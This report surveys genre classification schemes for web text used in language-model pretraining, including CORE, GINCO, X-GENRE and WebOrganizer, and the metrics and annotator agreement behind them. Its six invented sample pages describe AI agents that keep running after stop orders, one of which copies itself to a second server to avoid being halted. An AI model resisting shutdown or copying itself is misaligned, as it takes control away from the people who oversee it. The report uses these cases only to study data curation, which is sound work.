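# Separating fiction, speculation, news and opinion about AI in web-scale text collections

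## Genre, topic and truth in web text about AI

Automatic genre classification is the sorting of texts by computer into kinds, such as news report, short story, recipe or opinion column. Researchers were already working on it in the 1990s, partly in the hope of improving search engines. It is now also used to sort the text that companies and institutes copy in bulk from the web to train language models. A good deal of that text is about AI. Some of it reports what AI systems have done, some tells stories about fictional machines, and some argues over what machines might do one day. A person reading a page can usually tell which sort it is, but billions of pages have to be sorted by software, which makes mistakes.

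### Crawls and pretraining

A web crawl is a collection of pages that a program gathers by fetching one address after another and storing the results. Most open research into language models relies on the archives of Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes a new crawl about once a month. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages.

Developers use such archives for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. In the procedure that *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes, a training program gives the model all but the last word of a stretch of text and compares the model's prediction with the actual last word. The program then adjusts the model to reduce the error and moves on to the next stretch. Because the text itself contains the right answers, nobody has to label anything by hand, which makes pretraining on billions of pages affordable.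 The lack of genre labels never delayed developers either, because the procedure is the same for a ghost story as for a court report.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes filtering 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives down to 9.7 billion by removing spam, duplicates and anything not in English. Web pages from this filtered pool supplied 76.1% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the pretraining mixture. Academic papers and computer code made up most of the rest.

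A web crawl records technical information about each page, but not its genre. Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) lists the server's response code, the links on the page, its language and its "content type", which means a file format such as HTML or PDF, not a genre such as essay or story. Common Crawl also stores a plain-text version of the page, without the HTML code or images. Some publishers declare in a page's hidden code that it is, for example, a news article, but that label is lost when the text is extracted from the HTML. Common Crawl's *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025) describes labels added since then, which consist of a quality rating and a set of tags for a page's topic, among them medical, education, technology and science.

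Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) recall in *Organize the Web* that developers used to assemble training collections from named sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and a corpus of books. With such sources, developers knew roughly what kinds of text they were adding. With a web crawl they don't, because it mixes pages written for different purposes, such as forum threads for conversation, sales pages for selling products and government pages that explain how to renew a permit. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) uses similar examples to argue that one cannot name a communicative purpose for web pages as a whole.

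### Genre and register

A genre is a kind of text defined by its purpose and situation, whatever its subject. Kuzman, Rupnik and Ljubešić (2022) labelled about a thousand Slovenian web pages by hand for *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification*. They define genres as categories of text based on the author's purpose, the document's socially recognised function, conventional patterns of form, or some combination of these. They add that the field has no agreed definition and that most studies make up their own list of genres.

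The purpose of genres is less contentious. According to *Conventions and Mutual Expectations* (2022), they help readers grasp what an author is trying to do and let the author assume certain things about the reader. For example, someone who recognises a text as a short story does not take a murder in it for a real one.

Linguists also use a related term, register. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, define registers as varieties of language that belong to particular situations of use. They trace the term genre to discourse analysis and register to corpus linguistics, the study of language through large text collections. Some scholars distinguish the two strictly. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021), a survey that follows the linguist David Lee, reserves genre for categories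 like novels, poems and technical manuals, and register for the kind of language that a relationship between people calls for. On that view, a formal register can appear in an academic article or a sonnet.

People who build classifiers mostly ignore the difference between genre and register. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge that it has not mattered much in practice, and Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, describe registers as "also known as genres". From here on, this report uses *genre*, except when discussing CORE, a hand-labelled corpus of English web pages, and the labelling schemes based on it, where it uses *register*.

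### Topic, genre and truth

A page's topic is what it is about. An obituary of a chess champion shares a topic with a manual of chess openings and a genre with an obituary of a nun. Wettig and colleagues measured the distinction between topic and genre, and the result is useful.

They drew up 24 topics and 24 "formats". Format is their word for a page's style, intent and venue, and they note that earlier work made the same distinction under the names topic and genre. They then had small classifiers, trained to imitate the judgements of a large language model, assign one topic and one format to every page in a cleaned crawl of 200 billion tokens. To see how far the topic gives away the format, they computed the normalised mutual information,

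$$\mathrm{NMI}(T;F) = \frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)},$$

where $H(T)$ and $H(F)$ are the uncertainty about a page's topic and about its format, and $I(T;F)$ is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The measure is 0 if topic and format are independent and 1 if each fixes the other. It came out at about 0.10. There are exceptions, such as software development, which goes with documentation, but for the most part a page's subject is a poor guide to its kind.

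The same team also had an algorithm cluster the pages by similarity, with no predefined categories. The clusters matched topic (0.46 on the same measure) much more closely than format (0.13). Clustering by similarity therefore tends to sort pages by subject, and sorting them by genre requires specifying genre explicitly. However, a model assigned the labels, and the figure of 0.10 is an average over the whole web. One genre could still dominate particular subjects, and the average does not show the mix of genres in pages about AI.

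Developers may not sort web text by genre even when they could. The *Olmo 3* team used this tool to organise its web data and divided the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. It did not use the tool's format categories: "We only partition by topic, not format."

A page's topic and genre do not determine whether it is true. An early edition of the *Chicago Tribune* for 3 November 1948 reported that Thomas Dewey had beaten Harry Truman to the presidency, when Truman had won. The report was false but still news, because journalists wrote it in the usual newspaper form to tell the public what had happened the day before. Conversely, fiction can contain accurate information. Neal Stephenson's novel *Cryptonomicon* (1999) includes a real cipher, designed by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, that readers can work with a pack of cards.

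Truth and genre also call for different evidence. A news report that a company's software kept running after an order to stop could be worded identically whether the event happened or the reporter fell for a hoax. Its genre would be the same either way, but no program could determine from the words alone whether it was true. Someone would have to check with the company. Genre is much easier to identify from the text, because a writer who wants readers to take a text as a story usually helps them to do so. But a writer can compose a short story in the exact form of a news report, and then the words alone may not be enough to identify its genre either.

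### Six pages about an agent that kept running

Six invented pages will serve as test cases. In each one, an AI agent keeps running after somebody has told it to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

1. A news report of a real incident. (For the sake of the example, the incident happened.) A freight company's purchasing agent went on placing orders for forty minutes after a clerk had typed an instruction to stop. The reporter names the company and the day, and quotes a spokeswoman.
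2. A news report of a laboratory test. Researchers gave an agent a pretend office job and told it halfway through to shut down. In 7 runs out of 100 it carried on working.
3. A piece of fan fiction, that is, a story that an amateur writes with characters from somebody else's series. The ship's computer ignores the captain's order to power down, and the captain is half relieved.
4. A thought experiment in an essay. The author asks readers to suppose that an agent has the task of booking a hall, and works out why it might treat an order to stop as one more obstacle to the booking.
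5. A dated scenario of the future, told as a story. Under headings that run from March 2028 to January 2030, in the past tense and with named characters, an agent copies itself to a second server on the evening its operators try to halt it. The author means this as a forecast of sorts.
6. An opinion column. The columnist wants a law on stop switches and cites the freight company, the laboratory test, the essay and the scenario, with a joke about the ship's computer.

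A topic classifier would be right to put all six in the same category, and a list of search terms for runaway AI would match every one, but they differ in whether what they describe is true. The freight company's agent did keep running. So did the agent in the laboratory, but in a situation the researchers had staged, so a reader who remembered only that "an agent refused to stop" would have the fact right but misunderstand its significance. Nobody claims that the ship's computer or the agent with the hall to book exists. The scenario is written like history but describes future years. The column is opinion throughout, though two of the things it cites happened and the others did not.

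Developers might want to tell such pages apart because the mixture of genres affects what a model is good at. Myntti and colleagues found large differences on standard tests between small models trained on different registers. A more speculative reason applies specifically to text about AI. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that training text depicting misbehaving AI makes the trained model more likely to misbehave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis experimentally in *Alignment Pretraining*, and they point out that online writing about AI systems ranges from fiction to technical papers on AI safety. The hypothesis does not specify whether a story would have the same effect as a report. If the effects differed, a developer would have to separate stories from reports before doing anything about either.

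### Precision, recall and F1

Genre classifiers are evaluated by counting, and most published results can be reduced to three numbers. Suppose people read 100 web pages and mark 20 as fiction. A classifier then labels 15 of the same pages as fiction, including 12 of the 20 that people marked.

Precision is the share of the assigned labels that are right, here 12 out of 15, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the right labels that the classifier assigned, here 12 out of 20, or 0.60. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

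$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.60}{0.80 + 0.60} \approx 0.69.$$

An ordinary average would have given 0.70, so the choice hardly matters here, but it does when precision or recall is very low. A program that labelled all 100 pages as fiction would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.20. The ordinary average of those is 0.60, while F1 is 0.33. Accuracy, the share of all pages labelled correctly, can be misleadingly high in the opposite case. A program that labelled nothing as fiction would be right about 80 of the 100 pages but find no stories.

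Recall matters more for removing fiction from a collection, because every missed story stays in, while precision matters more for building a collection of only fiction. Both measure agreement with the people who labeled the pages, who do not always agree with one another.

When a classifier sorts text into several genres, each genre has its own F1 score, and there are two common ways to summarize performance in one number. Macro F1 is the plain average over genres, so a rare genre counts as much as a common one. Micro F1 pools all the individual decisions first, so the common genres dominate it. For example, if a classifier sorts 900 news reports and 100 stories, and mistakes 70 of each for the other, its F1 is 0.92 for news and 0.30 for fiction. Its macro F1 is 0.61 and its micro F1 is 0.86. A classifier can therefore have a good micro F1 and still miss most of the stories.

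Precision also depends on how common the genre is in the collection, so it can change when a classifier moves from a test set to a crawl. The first classifier above mislabeled 3 of the 80 pages that were not fiction as fiction. If it makes mistakes at the same rate on 1,000 pages that include the same 20 stories, it will still find 12 of the stories, but it will also mislabel about 37 other pages. Its precision will fall from 0.80 to about 0.24.

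## Category schemes and where stories, speculation and news fall in them

A genre classifier can only assign the labels in its category scheme, so if the scheme has no label for short stories, even a classifier with a perfect F1 score cannot identify them. The main schemes range from nine labels to 55, and some allow several labels per page. Depending on the scheme, a short story is grouped with news reports, with poems or in a catch-all category.

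### CORE and its shorter descendant

CORE, the Corpus of Online Registers of English, consists of nearly 50,000 pages that its makers collected through Google searches in November and December 2012. *Register identification from the unrestricted open Web* (Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues, 2022) describes its scheme of 8 main registers divided into 47 subregisters. The main registers are Narrative, Informational description, Opinion, Informational persuasion, How-to, Interactive discussion, Spoken and Lyrical. Each has a residual subregister, such as "Other narrative", for pages that fit none of its named ones. CORE's makers developed the list while people were labelling the pages, so it reflects what the searches turned up. For example, they added a subregister for travel blogs because these kept appearing.

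Narrative covers texts that recount events, real or invented. It has eight subregisters: News report/blog, Sports report, Personal blog, Travel blog, Historical article, Magazine article, Short story and Other narrative. Of the six sample pages, the report on the freight company and the fan fiction about the ship's computer therefore share a main register and differ only in subregister. When annotators agreed on a page's main register but not on its subregister, the page kept only the main label, which does not distinguish stories from reports.

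Not all fiction falls under Narrative. A film script belongs to Spoken, along with interviews and speeches, and a poem that tells a story belongs to Lyrical, along with prayers. Opinion blogs, reviews and letters to the editor come under Opinion, while editorials and persuasive essays come under Informational persuasion, along with product descriptions. A column arguing for a law on AI stop switches could therefore fall under either main register, depending on whether it runs in a newspaper or on a blog. Laippala and colleagues acknowledge that a personal blog (Narrative) and an opinion blog (Opinion) can look more alike than a personal blog and a news article, which are both Narrative.

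Narrative is by far the most common main register in CORE, mostly because it includes news, sport and blogs. Short story is not among the ten most frequent subregisters, and the scheme's next revision does not include it.

Henriksson and colleagues use that revision for Multilingual CORE, a collection of 72,504 pages in 16 languages. The revised scheme has 25 labels: 9 main registers (the original eight plus Machine-translated) and 16 subregisters. The revisers dropped categories that were rare or poorly defined, and Narrative now has only the subregisters News report, Sports report and Narrative blog. They kept Recipe and Encyclopedia article, which are also small, because their language is distinctive, and dropped some larger classes whose language is less distinctive.

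The shorter scheme can still separate a short story from a news report, but only indirectly. A news report gets two labels, Narrative and News report, while a short story gets only Narrative. Every other narrative that is not news, sport or a blog also gets only Narrative, including historical and magazine articles, whose subregisters were dropped too. Pages labelled only Narrative form the third-largest class under Narrative, and Henriksson and colleagues cite linguistic research in which such pages resemble informational description. Collecting them to find fiction would bring in a lot of other material. Poetry is easier to find because the scheme keeps the Lyrical label, so a ballad about a ship's computer would get a literary label that a prose version would not.

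*propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compilers of HPLT 3.0, a large collection of crawled text, have already applied register labels at web scale.

### Objective, subjective and literary text

The Slovenian collection GINCO has 24 categories. Kuzman and colleagues took many of them from CORE's subregisters, whose names are mostly familiar, but left out CORE's eight main registers. Linguists who had studied CORE had found that some main registers combined texts with quite different functions, while similar texts were placed far apart. GINCO instead has seven groups: objective informative text, subjective reporting, opinion, promotion, dialogue, literature, and formatted text such as lists of questions and answers. The 24th category, Other, is for pages with no clear purpose or one that the other categories do not cover.

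This arrangement puts stories and reports in separate groups. Prose is in the literature group with Lyrical and Script/Drama, while News/Reporting is in the objective group. Opinionated News is the only category in the subjective reporting group, and its definition differs from that of News/Reporting only in replacing "objective" with "subjective". The opinion column would go under Opinion/Argumentation, the category for texts in which authors give their views or relate their own experience.

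Two details in the definitions matter for pages about AI. GINCO defines Prose as "a literary running text that consists of paragraphs", which describes form and doesn't mention invention. A memoir in a literary style would therefore qualify, while an invented incident written up in flat, official language might not. The word "objective" in the definition of News/Reporting also describes manner, so the *Chicago Tribune*'s false report of Dewey's victory would count as News/Reporting.

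Both news categories cover events that are recent or will happen in the near future. This is sensible for a report on next month's election, but the wording does not distinguish scheduled events from ones the writer merely expects, so a confident forecast about AI systems could be classified as news.

Literature was rare on the Slovenian web. Lyrical and Script/Drama each had fewer than five examples among 1,002 labelled pages, so Kuzman and colleagues merged both into Other before training classifiers. For an even shorter list of 12 labels, they also merged Prose into Other. Classifiers scored better on that list, but it put short stories under the same label as pages with no recognisable purpose.

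Kuzman, Mozetič and Ljubešić (2023), in *ChatGPT*, use a scheme called X-GENRE, which has only nine labels: Information/Explanation, Instruction, Legal, News, Opinion/Argumentation, Promotion, Prose/Lyrical, Forum and Other. It combines the categories of CORE, GINCO and Serge Sharoff's Functional Text Dimensions so that a classifier can learn from all three collections at once.

X-GENRE defines News as "an objective or subjective text which reports on an event", if the event is recent or about to happen. This merges GINCO's two kinds of news into one. A partisan account of the freight company's forty minutes, written to make the company look reckless, is therefore News, as is the sober account. Selecting News to get neutral reporting will also bring in some opinion. Slanted reports do not fall under the separate label Opinion/Argumentation, which is for editorials, essays, reviews and blogs.

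Prose/Lyrical covers literary text with no practical purpose other than to give pleasure. The examples are lyrics, poems, prayers, jokes, novels and short stories, so this label isn't limited to fiction either. The fan fiction fits easily, but the dated scenario is harder to place because its author means it as a forecast, which is a practical purpose.

Kuzman and colleagues convert CORE's labels into X-GENRE's with a table that maps bare Narrative pages to Prose/Lyrical and narrative blogs to Opinion/Argumentation. Henriksson and colleagues used the same conversion to compare the two schemes, but they object to both steps. Bare Narrative pages are closer in language to informational text, and people who narrate something on a blog are not usually arguing a case. A page labelled Prose/Lyrical in a converted collection may therefore be no more literary than a company history.

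A short list of labels also forces odd choices. Kuzman and colleagues gave ChatGPT the nine labels and a message to a bereaved family. It replied "Condolence", a good answer that was not on the list. When they told it to choose from the list, it chose "Other". Speculation about AI has no label of its own either, but a classifier will often find one that seems to fit.

### Degrees of likeness

In Sharoff's Functional Text Dimensions, annotators judge how closely a page resembles a typical text of each kind, instead of deciding whether it is news. They do this on 18 dimensions that stand for general functions such as informative reporting and argumentation, and fictional content has its own dimension. They rely on their impression of the text rather than a checklist of linguistic features.

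As an invented example, suppose the scores ran from 0 to 1. The fan fiction might get 1 for fiction and 0 for reporting. The dated scenario might get 0.7 for fiction and 0.5 for reporting, since it has dates, names and the past tense of a chronicle. Those scores would give a developer information that neither the Prose nor the News label could. The developer would still have to choose a threshold to decide what to do with the page, and 0.7 could fall on either side of it. The scores also would not establish that the scenario is speculative, since a satirical news story or a historical novel could have the same two scores.

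Sharoff's scheme has had little influence on the labels that crawls now carry. Kuzman and colleagues avoided some of its category names, such as "commpuff", in GINCO because they wanted labels that ordinary corpus users would recognise. A later annotation project kept only 9 of its 18 dimensions. In X-GENRE, each page that Sharoff's annotators had scored by degrees received a single label.

### Topics and formats in WebOrganizer

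Wettig and colleagues used WebOrganizer to sort web pages by topic and format, with 24 categories for each. They started from existing web directories, asked a large language model to sort sample pages into draft categories, and revised the drafts where it had trouble. They wanted short lists in which each category had a reasonable share of the web. They also adjusted the categories to what a model can work out from a page's address and text. For example, they merged comment sections and discussion forums into one format because the model could not reliably tell them apart.

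Four of the formats matter most for the sample pages. Creative Writing covers pages that consist of "a short story, chapters from a novel, poem or song lyrics". A News Article is "written by journalists on current events and published by news organizations". Nonfiction Writing covers long reads, profiles, editorials, essays, obituaries and memoirs by journalists and other professional writers. A Personal Blog is written by an individual, "typically relating personal experiences and opinions". The remaining formats include Academic Writing, Knowledge Article, Comment Section, Tutorial, Product Page, Legal Notices and Spam.

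These definitions depend as much on who wrote a page and where it appeared as on how it reads. If the freight company had described the incident on its own site, the page would be News (Org.), a separate format for press releases and company blogs. The laboratory test could appear as Academic Writing in the researchers' paper, as News (Org.) in their institute's announcement and as News Article in the journalist's report. The distinction is useful for text about AI because companies publish a good deal about their own systems. But the publisher is not always clear from the text of a page, and the choice of format then depends largely on the web address.

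Opinion has no format of its own. The column on stop switches counts as Nonfiction Writing, along with obituaries and memoirs, but would count as a Personal Blog if an amateur had written it. The essay with the thought experiment is classified the same way. "Nonfiction" accurately describes the essay as a whole, although the agent booking a hall in the thought experiment is as imaginary as the ship's computer.

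Under the topic list's rules, text in a literary style takes the topic of its contents, so a story about a football team is Sports & Fitness, not Literature. Literature is for writing *about* literature and for neighbouring fields such as philosophy. Classifying stories by subject is a good rule because the format already records that the page is a story, so the topic can record its subject. A developer could then select Creative Writing on one particular subject, which neither CORE nor X-GENRE makes possible.

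WebOrganizer's topics work less well for AI, because none of the 24 is AI. The six sample pages could therefore be scattered over several topics. The freight company's agent might go to Transportation, which includes shipping and logistics, and the laboratory test to Science & Technology. The column is about legislation, which comes under Politics. The thought experiment could count as philosophy and go to Literature, the one topic from which the rule excludes the fan fiction. Anyone studying the mix of genres in text about AI would have to find the AI pages another way, such as with search terms, and use only WebOrganizer's formats.

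### Labels for training data since 2025

Newer labelling projects for pretraining data record many properties of each page. Essential AI's *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels 23.6 billion web pages in each of 12 categories, including subject matter (on a scheme like the Dewey Decimal System), the reader's presumed education and the depth of reasoning. There are two lists of page types, and the more detailed one comes from WebOrganizer. Every category allows a second label when a page fits two, so the dated scenario could be labelled Creative Writing first and Nonfiction Writing second.

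One of the 12 categories, Technical Correctness, comes close to recording factual status. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026), which adds two categories to the scheme, describes it as "factual and syntactic correctness". It is one of several quality measures, and a page with a low score could still be news, as the report of Dewey's victory was. Correctness hardly applies to the fan fiction, and a forecast for 2029 is neither correct nor incorrect when its author writes it. The score also combines facts with syntax, so a low one could mean a falsehood or a garbled sentence.

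The categories that *Unlocking Latent Value* adds include time-sensitivity, with breaking news and stock prices at the top of the scale. This category would probably help pick out the report on the freight company. However, it measures how soon a page goes out of date, and a forecast can go out of date quickly too.

Idahl and colleagues trained small language models to fill in 18 fields for each page, and have released more than three billion such records. One field is the content type, and the model can give a page several of its 18 values. A "creative" page has entertainment or art as its main purpose. This is the only literary label in these lists whose definition explicitly mentions fictional content, although its examples include movie reviews alongside short stories, poems and games. A separate type covers reviews, so a movie review could get either label or both. A "news report" describes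 events neutrally with little analysis, an "opinion editorial" tries to persuade, and an "analytical" page develops arguments or presents findings.

Idahl and colleagues' scheme has no field for whether the events on a page took place. They started with more properties and kept those that would each give developers a distinct way to filter data. The fields they kept include commercial bias, personal information and business sector, which has 37 possible values. Another field, a neutral one-sentence description that the model writes for every page, might still identify some fiction, because it may mention what kind of document the page is. A description that began "Short story about a ship's computer" would be easy to search for. But they left this field out of their tests, so nobody knows how often it would mention that a page is fiction.

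### The six pages placed

The placements below apply the written definitions to the six sample pages. A trained classifier might decide some of them differently.

| Scheme | 1. News of a real incident | 2. News of a laboratory test | 3. Fan fiction | 4. Thought experiment in an essay | 5. Dated scenario | 6. Opinion column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | Narrative: News report | Narrative: News report | Narrative: Short story | Informational persuasion: Persuasive article or essay | Narrative: Short story or Other narrative | Informational persuasion: Editorial; on a blog, Opinion: Opinion blog |
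| Multilingual CORE | Narrative: News report | Narrative: News report | Narrative only | Informational persuasion only; on a blog, Opinion: Opinion blog | Narrative only | Informational persuasion: News & opinion blog or editorial; or Opinion: Opinion blog |
| GINCO (24 labels) | News/Reporting | News/Reporting | Prose | Opinion/Argumentation | Prose or Other | Opinion/Argumentation |
| X-GENRE | News | News | Prose/Lyrical | Opinion/Argumentation | Prose/Lyrical, Opinion/Argumentation or Other | Opinion/Argumentation |
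| Functional Text Dimensions | Close to reporting | Close to reporting | Close to fiction | Close to argumentation | Close to fiction, partly to reporting | Close to argumentation |
| WebOrganizer (formats) | News Article | News Article | Creative Writing | Nonfiction Writing or Personal Blog | Creative Writing or Nonfiction Writing | Nonfiction Writing |
| propella-1 (content types) | News report | News report | Creative | Analytical, perhaps also opinion editorial | Creative, analytical or both | Opinion editorial |

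The incident and the laboratory test correctly have the same label in every row, because both pages are news reports. But a developer who selected news to teach a model how AI agents behave in the world would also select reports of behaviour that researchers had staged. To tell the two apart, a program would have to use what each report says about the circumstances, which a genre label does not record.

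The news reports are also easy to separate from the fan fiction, except in Multilingual CORE, where the story is labelled only Narrative. Most of the schemes would be adequate if every page about AI were as typical of its kind as these three. The scenario is harder to classify because it has the form of a story but the purpose of a forecast, and the definitions refer sometimes to form and sometimes to purpose. It is literature under GINCO's definition of Prose, which concerns form, but not under X-GENRE's definition, which concerns purpose, although a classifier trained on novels and short stories may well label it as literature.

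Allowing several labels per page is of limited help in identifying scenarios about the future. A scenario labelled both Narrative and Opinion would be grouped with many different kinds of pages, because these two registers often combine in CORE, for example in news reports that shade into opinion blogs. The labels would show that the page combines narrative and opinion, but not that its events are in the future.

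### Where speculation goes

The label lists of CORE, Multilingual CORE, GINCO, X-GENRE, WebOrganizer and propella-1 have no class for speculation, forecasts, scenarios or hypothetical cases. *Essential-Web v1.0* takes its detailed list of page types from WebOrganizer, so that list probably lacks one too.

Category schemes probably lack a category for speculation partly because of how people make them. CORE drew its categories from the pages it sampled, and Wettig and colleagues kept only categories that covered a fair share of the web. Speculation about what might happen may be too small a share of all pages to be included, even if it is a large share of pages about AI. Laippala and colleagues suggest another reason: genres with firm conventions, such as poems, are easy to name, while looser ones get vague names. Speculative writing has few conventions of its own. It borrows the form of the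 essay, short story, news report or academic paper, so a classifier that relies on form will label it as one of those.

One could argue that speculation should not be a 25th format. Speculation is text that sets out what might happen or might be true without claiming that it is so, which describes the status of the claims, not the kind of document. A news report or a court judgment can contain a paragraph of speculation. On that view, speculation should have a separate field, so that a text could be labelled as both an essay and speculative. Essential-Web and propella-1 already have the structure for this. The field would be hard to define, because many pages about AI move within a few paragraphs between what a system did, what it might do and what an imaginary system would do.

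Speculation is currently spread across labels that developers would rarely want to remove whole. Suppose a developer used X-GENRE to remove speculative pages about AI from a collection. The thought experiment is under Opinion/Argumentation, which accounted for 18% of the pages in a random English sample of 100 and 11% in a Slovenian sample of the same size. Removing that label would also remove the column on stop switches, which cites two real events, along with every product review and personal essay. Removing Prose/Lyrical would discard far fewer pages, since it made up 0% and 1% of the same samples, but it would leave the thought experiment in and remove only the fan fiction and perhaps the scenario. Removing News would leave all three in and take out the only two sample pages that mainly report something an AI agent did.

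## How people label web pages, and pages of mixed genre

A classifier learns a category scheme from pages that people have labeled, so it also learns the labelers' mistakes and disagreements. CORE is the best-documented case.

### Collecting the pages

Earlier genre collections mostly started from a list of genres and looked for pages to match, which left out pages that fit no genre on the list. Biber, Egbert and Davies avoided this in *Exploring the composition of the searchable web* by searching Google for very common three-word sequences, such as "is not the" and "and from the", which can appear on a page about any topic. They saved 800 to 1,000 links from each search, going 80 to 100 pages deep into the results to reduce the effect of Google's ranking.

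They drew 53,424 addresses at random from the resulting collection, all from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and skipped pages with fewer than 75 words. When they downloaded the pages seven months later, 3,713 had disappeared and another 1,140 were mostly pictures, which left 48,571. The sample represents what Google could find in 2012, and today's crawls have a different mix. Henriksson and colleagues note that Common Crawl includes more commercial pages and legal notices.

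### Four coders and a decision tree

The first plan was to show people a list of registers and ask them to pick one. Egbert, Biber and Davies, in *Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification*, report that coders agreed too rarely for this to work. Over ten pilot studies they replaced the list with a series of questions about the situation in which somebody produced the text:

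1. Was the text originally spoken, like an interview, or written?
2. If it was written, is it an exchange between several people, as in a forum, or the work of one author or a team?
3. If it has an author or a team, is its main purpose to narrate events, describe information, express an opinion, persuade with facts, give instructions or express something in lyrics?
4. Which subregister fits best, from a short list that depends on the earlier answers?

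A coder's first three answers determined the page's main register. Coders who decided that a page was written, had one author and narrated events had chosen Narrative, and then saw a list of subregisters that included news report, short story and travel blog. On the first screen, experienced coders could also pick from a menu of seven common subregisters that included news report but not short story. Coders answered a separate question about reader comments at the end, because coders in the pilots had disagreed over whether a page with many comments was a discussion.

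Egbert and colleagues recruited 908 coders through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 11 cents a page. Each coder first watched a seven-minute tutorial and labelled a practice page. Four coders independently judged each page. They worked from its web address, so they could see the layout and pictures missing from the plain text a classifier usually gets.

None of the questions is about whether the events on a page happened. The initial scheme came a little closer to that distinction. It had one main register for non-fiction narrative and another for fiction and personal narrative, although the second put novels together with diaries and blogs. Egbert and colleagues merged the two during the pilots because they thought the registers differed mostly in objectivity and the subregister would still record that difference. But the subregister records it only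 when coders agree on one. At least three of the four coders chose Short story for 117 pages and Novel for 32, compared with 7,967 for News report.

### From votes to labels

In the published corpus, Laippala and colleagues keep a label if at least two of the four coders chose it, applying this rule separately to main registers and subregisters. Suppose a blogger retells the story of the freight company's forty minutes and spends half the post complaining about the company. Two coders decide that the purpose is to narrate events, and choose the main register Narrative and the subregister News report. The other two decide that the purpose is to express an opinion, and choose Opinion and Opinion blog. Each label has two votes, so the page keeps all four and is a hybrid, a page with features of two or more genres.

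Each coder in CORE could choose only one main register for a page, so a hybrid is always inferred from a divided vote. When all four coders choose different registers, the page gets no label. Laippala and colleagues give the example of a page that one coder labelled a discussion, another a narrative, another instructions and another a spoken text.

The table applies the two-coder rule to the votes that Egbert and colleagues published. Their total is 48,147 because they started from a rounded 53,000 pages. The number of four-way splits is the remainder after subtracting their other counts.

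| Votes on the main register | Pages | Share | Main registers kept | Pairs of coders who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for one register | 17,511 | 36.4% | One | 6 of 6 |
| 3 against 1 | 15,684 | 32.6% | One | 3 of 6 |
| 2 against 2 | 5,682 | 11.8% | Two | 2 of 6 |
| 2 for one, 1 each for two others | 8,515 | 17.7% | One | 1 of 6 |
| 4 different registers | 755 | 1.6% | None | 0 of 6 |

The fourth row is a problem for anyone interested in mixed pages. Biber and colleagues discuss a post about the cyclist Bradley Wiggins and his team at the Tour de France, which two coders called a news report, one a description of a person and one an opinion blog. They think it serves all three purposes. Under the two-coder rule, the page is labelled only as Narrative and News report, and a classifier trained on it will learn to treat similar pages as news. Nearly 18% of the pages have a single main register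 that only half of the coders chose.

Coders can also disagree within a main register. If two coders took the dated scenario for a short story and two took it for a news report, all four would have voted Narrative, and the page would count as perfect agreement on the main register. CORE would still give it both subregister labels. Multilingual CORE has no label for short stories, so it would probably label the page only Narrative and News report, the same as the report on the freight company.

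### What the agreement figures measure

Researchers usually summarise the quality of such labels with an agreement figure, but the figures for CORE (69%), GINCO (0.71) and FinCORE (80%) measure different things. FinCORE is a collection of 10,754 Finnish pages that Skantsi and Laippala (2023), in *Analyzing the unrestricted web*, present as a counterpart to CORE, with a closely related scheme.

In CORE, at least three of four coders chose the same main register for 69% of pages (the first two rows of the table combined) and the same subregister for 51%. Most other projects had two annotators, and the closest equivalent in CORE is how often two coders agreed, which was about 60% of the time (the last column of the table averaged over all pages).

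Some of that agreement is luck. Narrative is so common that two people who chose at random, in the usual proportions, would often both choose it. Fleiss' kappa, the other statistic that Egbert and colleagues report, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} \approx \frac{0.60 - 0.24}{1 - 0.24} \approx 0.47,$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement between pairs of coders and $P_e$ the agreement to expect by chance. The kappa of 0.47 is the published value, and a chance level of about 0.24 follows from it. By a common rule of thumb, 0.47 counts as "moderate agreement".

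GINCO's 0.71 is a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure closely related to kappa. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's minimum for acceptable data is 0.67. Kuzman and colleagues calculated the figure from two annotators' primary labels, chosen from 24 categories before the two discussed difficult cases. The labels matched for 73% of the texts. With so many categories, only about 7% would match by chance, so 73% is a better result here than it would be for CORE's eight main registers.

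But the GINCO annotators also had an easier job. Both were doctoral students in computational linguistics, one had written the scheme, and their guidelines described the typical language of each genre. They could give a text up to three labels. Beforehand, the team had set aside 123 unsuitable documents, including some that mixed several texts inseparably, and had split others into parts, such as a news article and the comments below it. Some of the pages that divided CORE's coders would have been set aside or split before GINCO's annotators saw them.

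FinCORE's 80% agreement, quoted by Henriksson and colleagues, is not corrected for chance. Trained experts with native-level Finnish each labelled their own share of the texts, with up to two labels per text, and the figure comes from a sample that two of them labelled. Similar samples gave 78% for French and 84% for Swedish. The gap between 80% and CORE's 60% suggests that training helps a lot. Some of the gap may also come from the second label, since the Finnish experts could record a mixture where a CORE coder had to choose one label.

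Reported agreement between annotators can differ widely even for a single scheme. Kuzman and colleagues report that Sharoff's Functional Text Dimensions reached an alpha above 0.76 in his own project but only 0.497 in a later one with half as many dimensions. They also cite his alpha of 0.66 for CORE's main registers, where Egbert and colleagues found a kappa of 0.47. Alpha and kappa have almost the same value in a collection this large, so he probably used different pages or votes.

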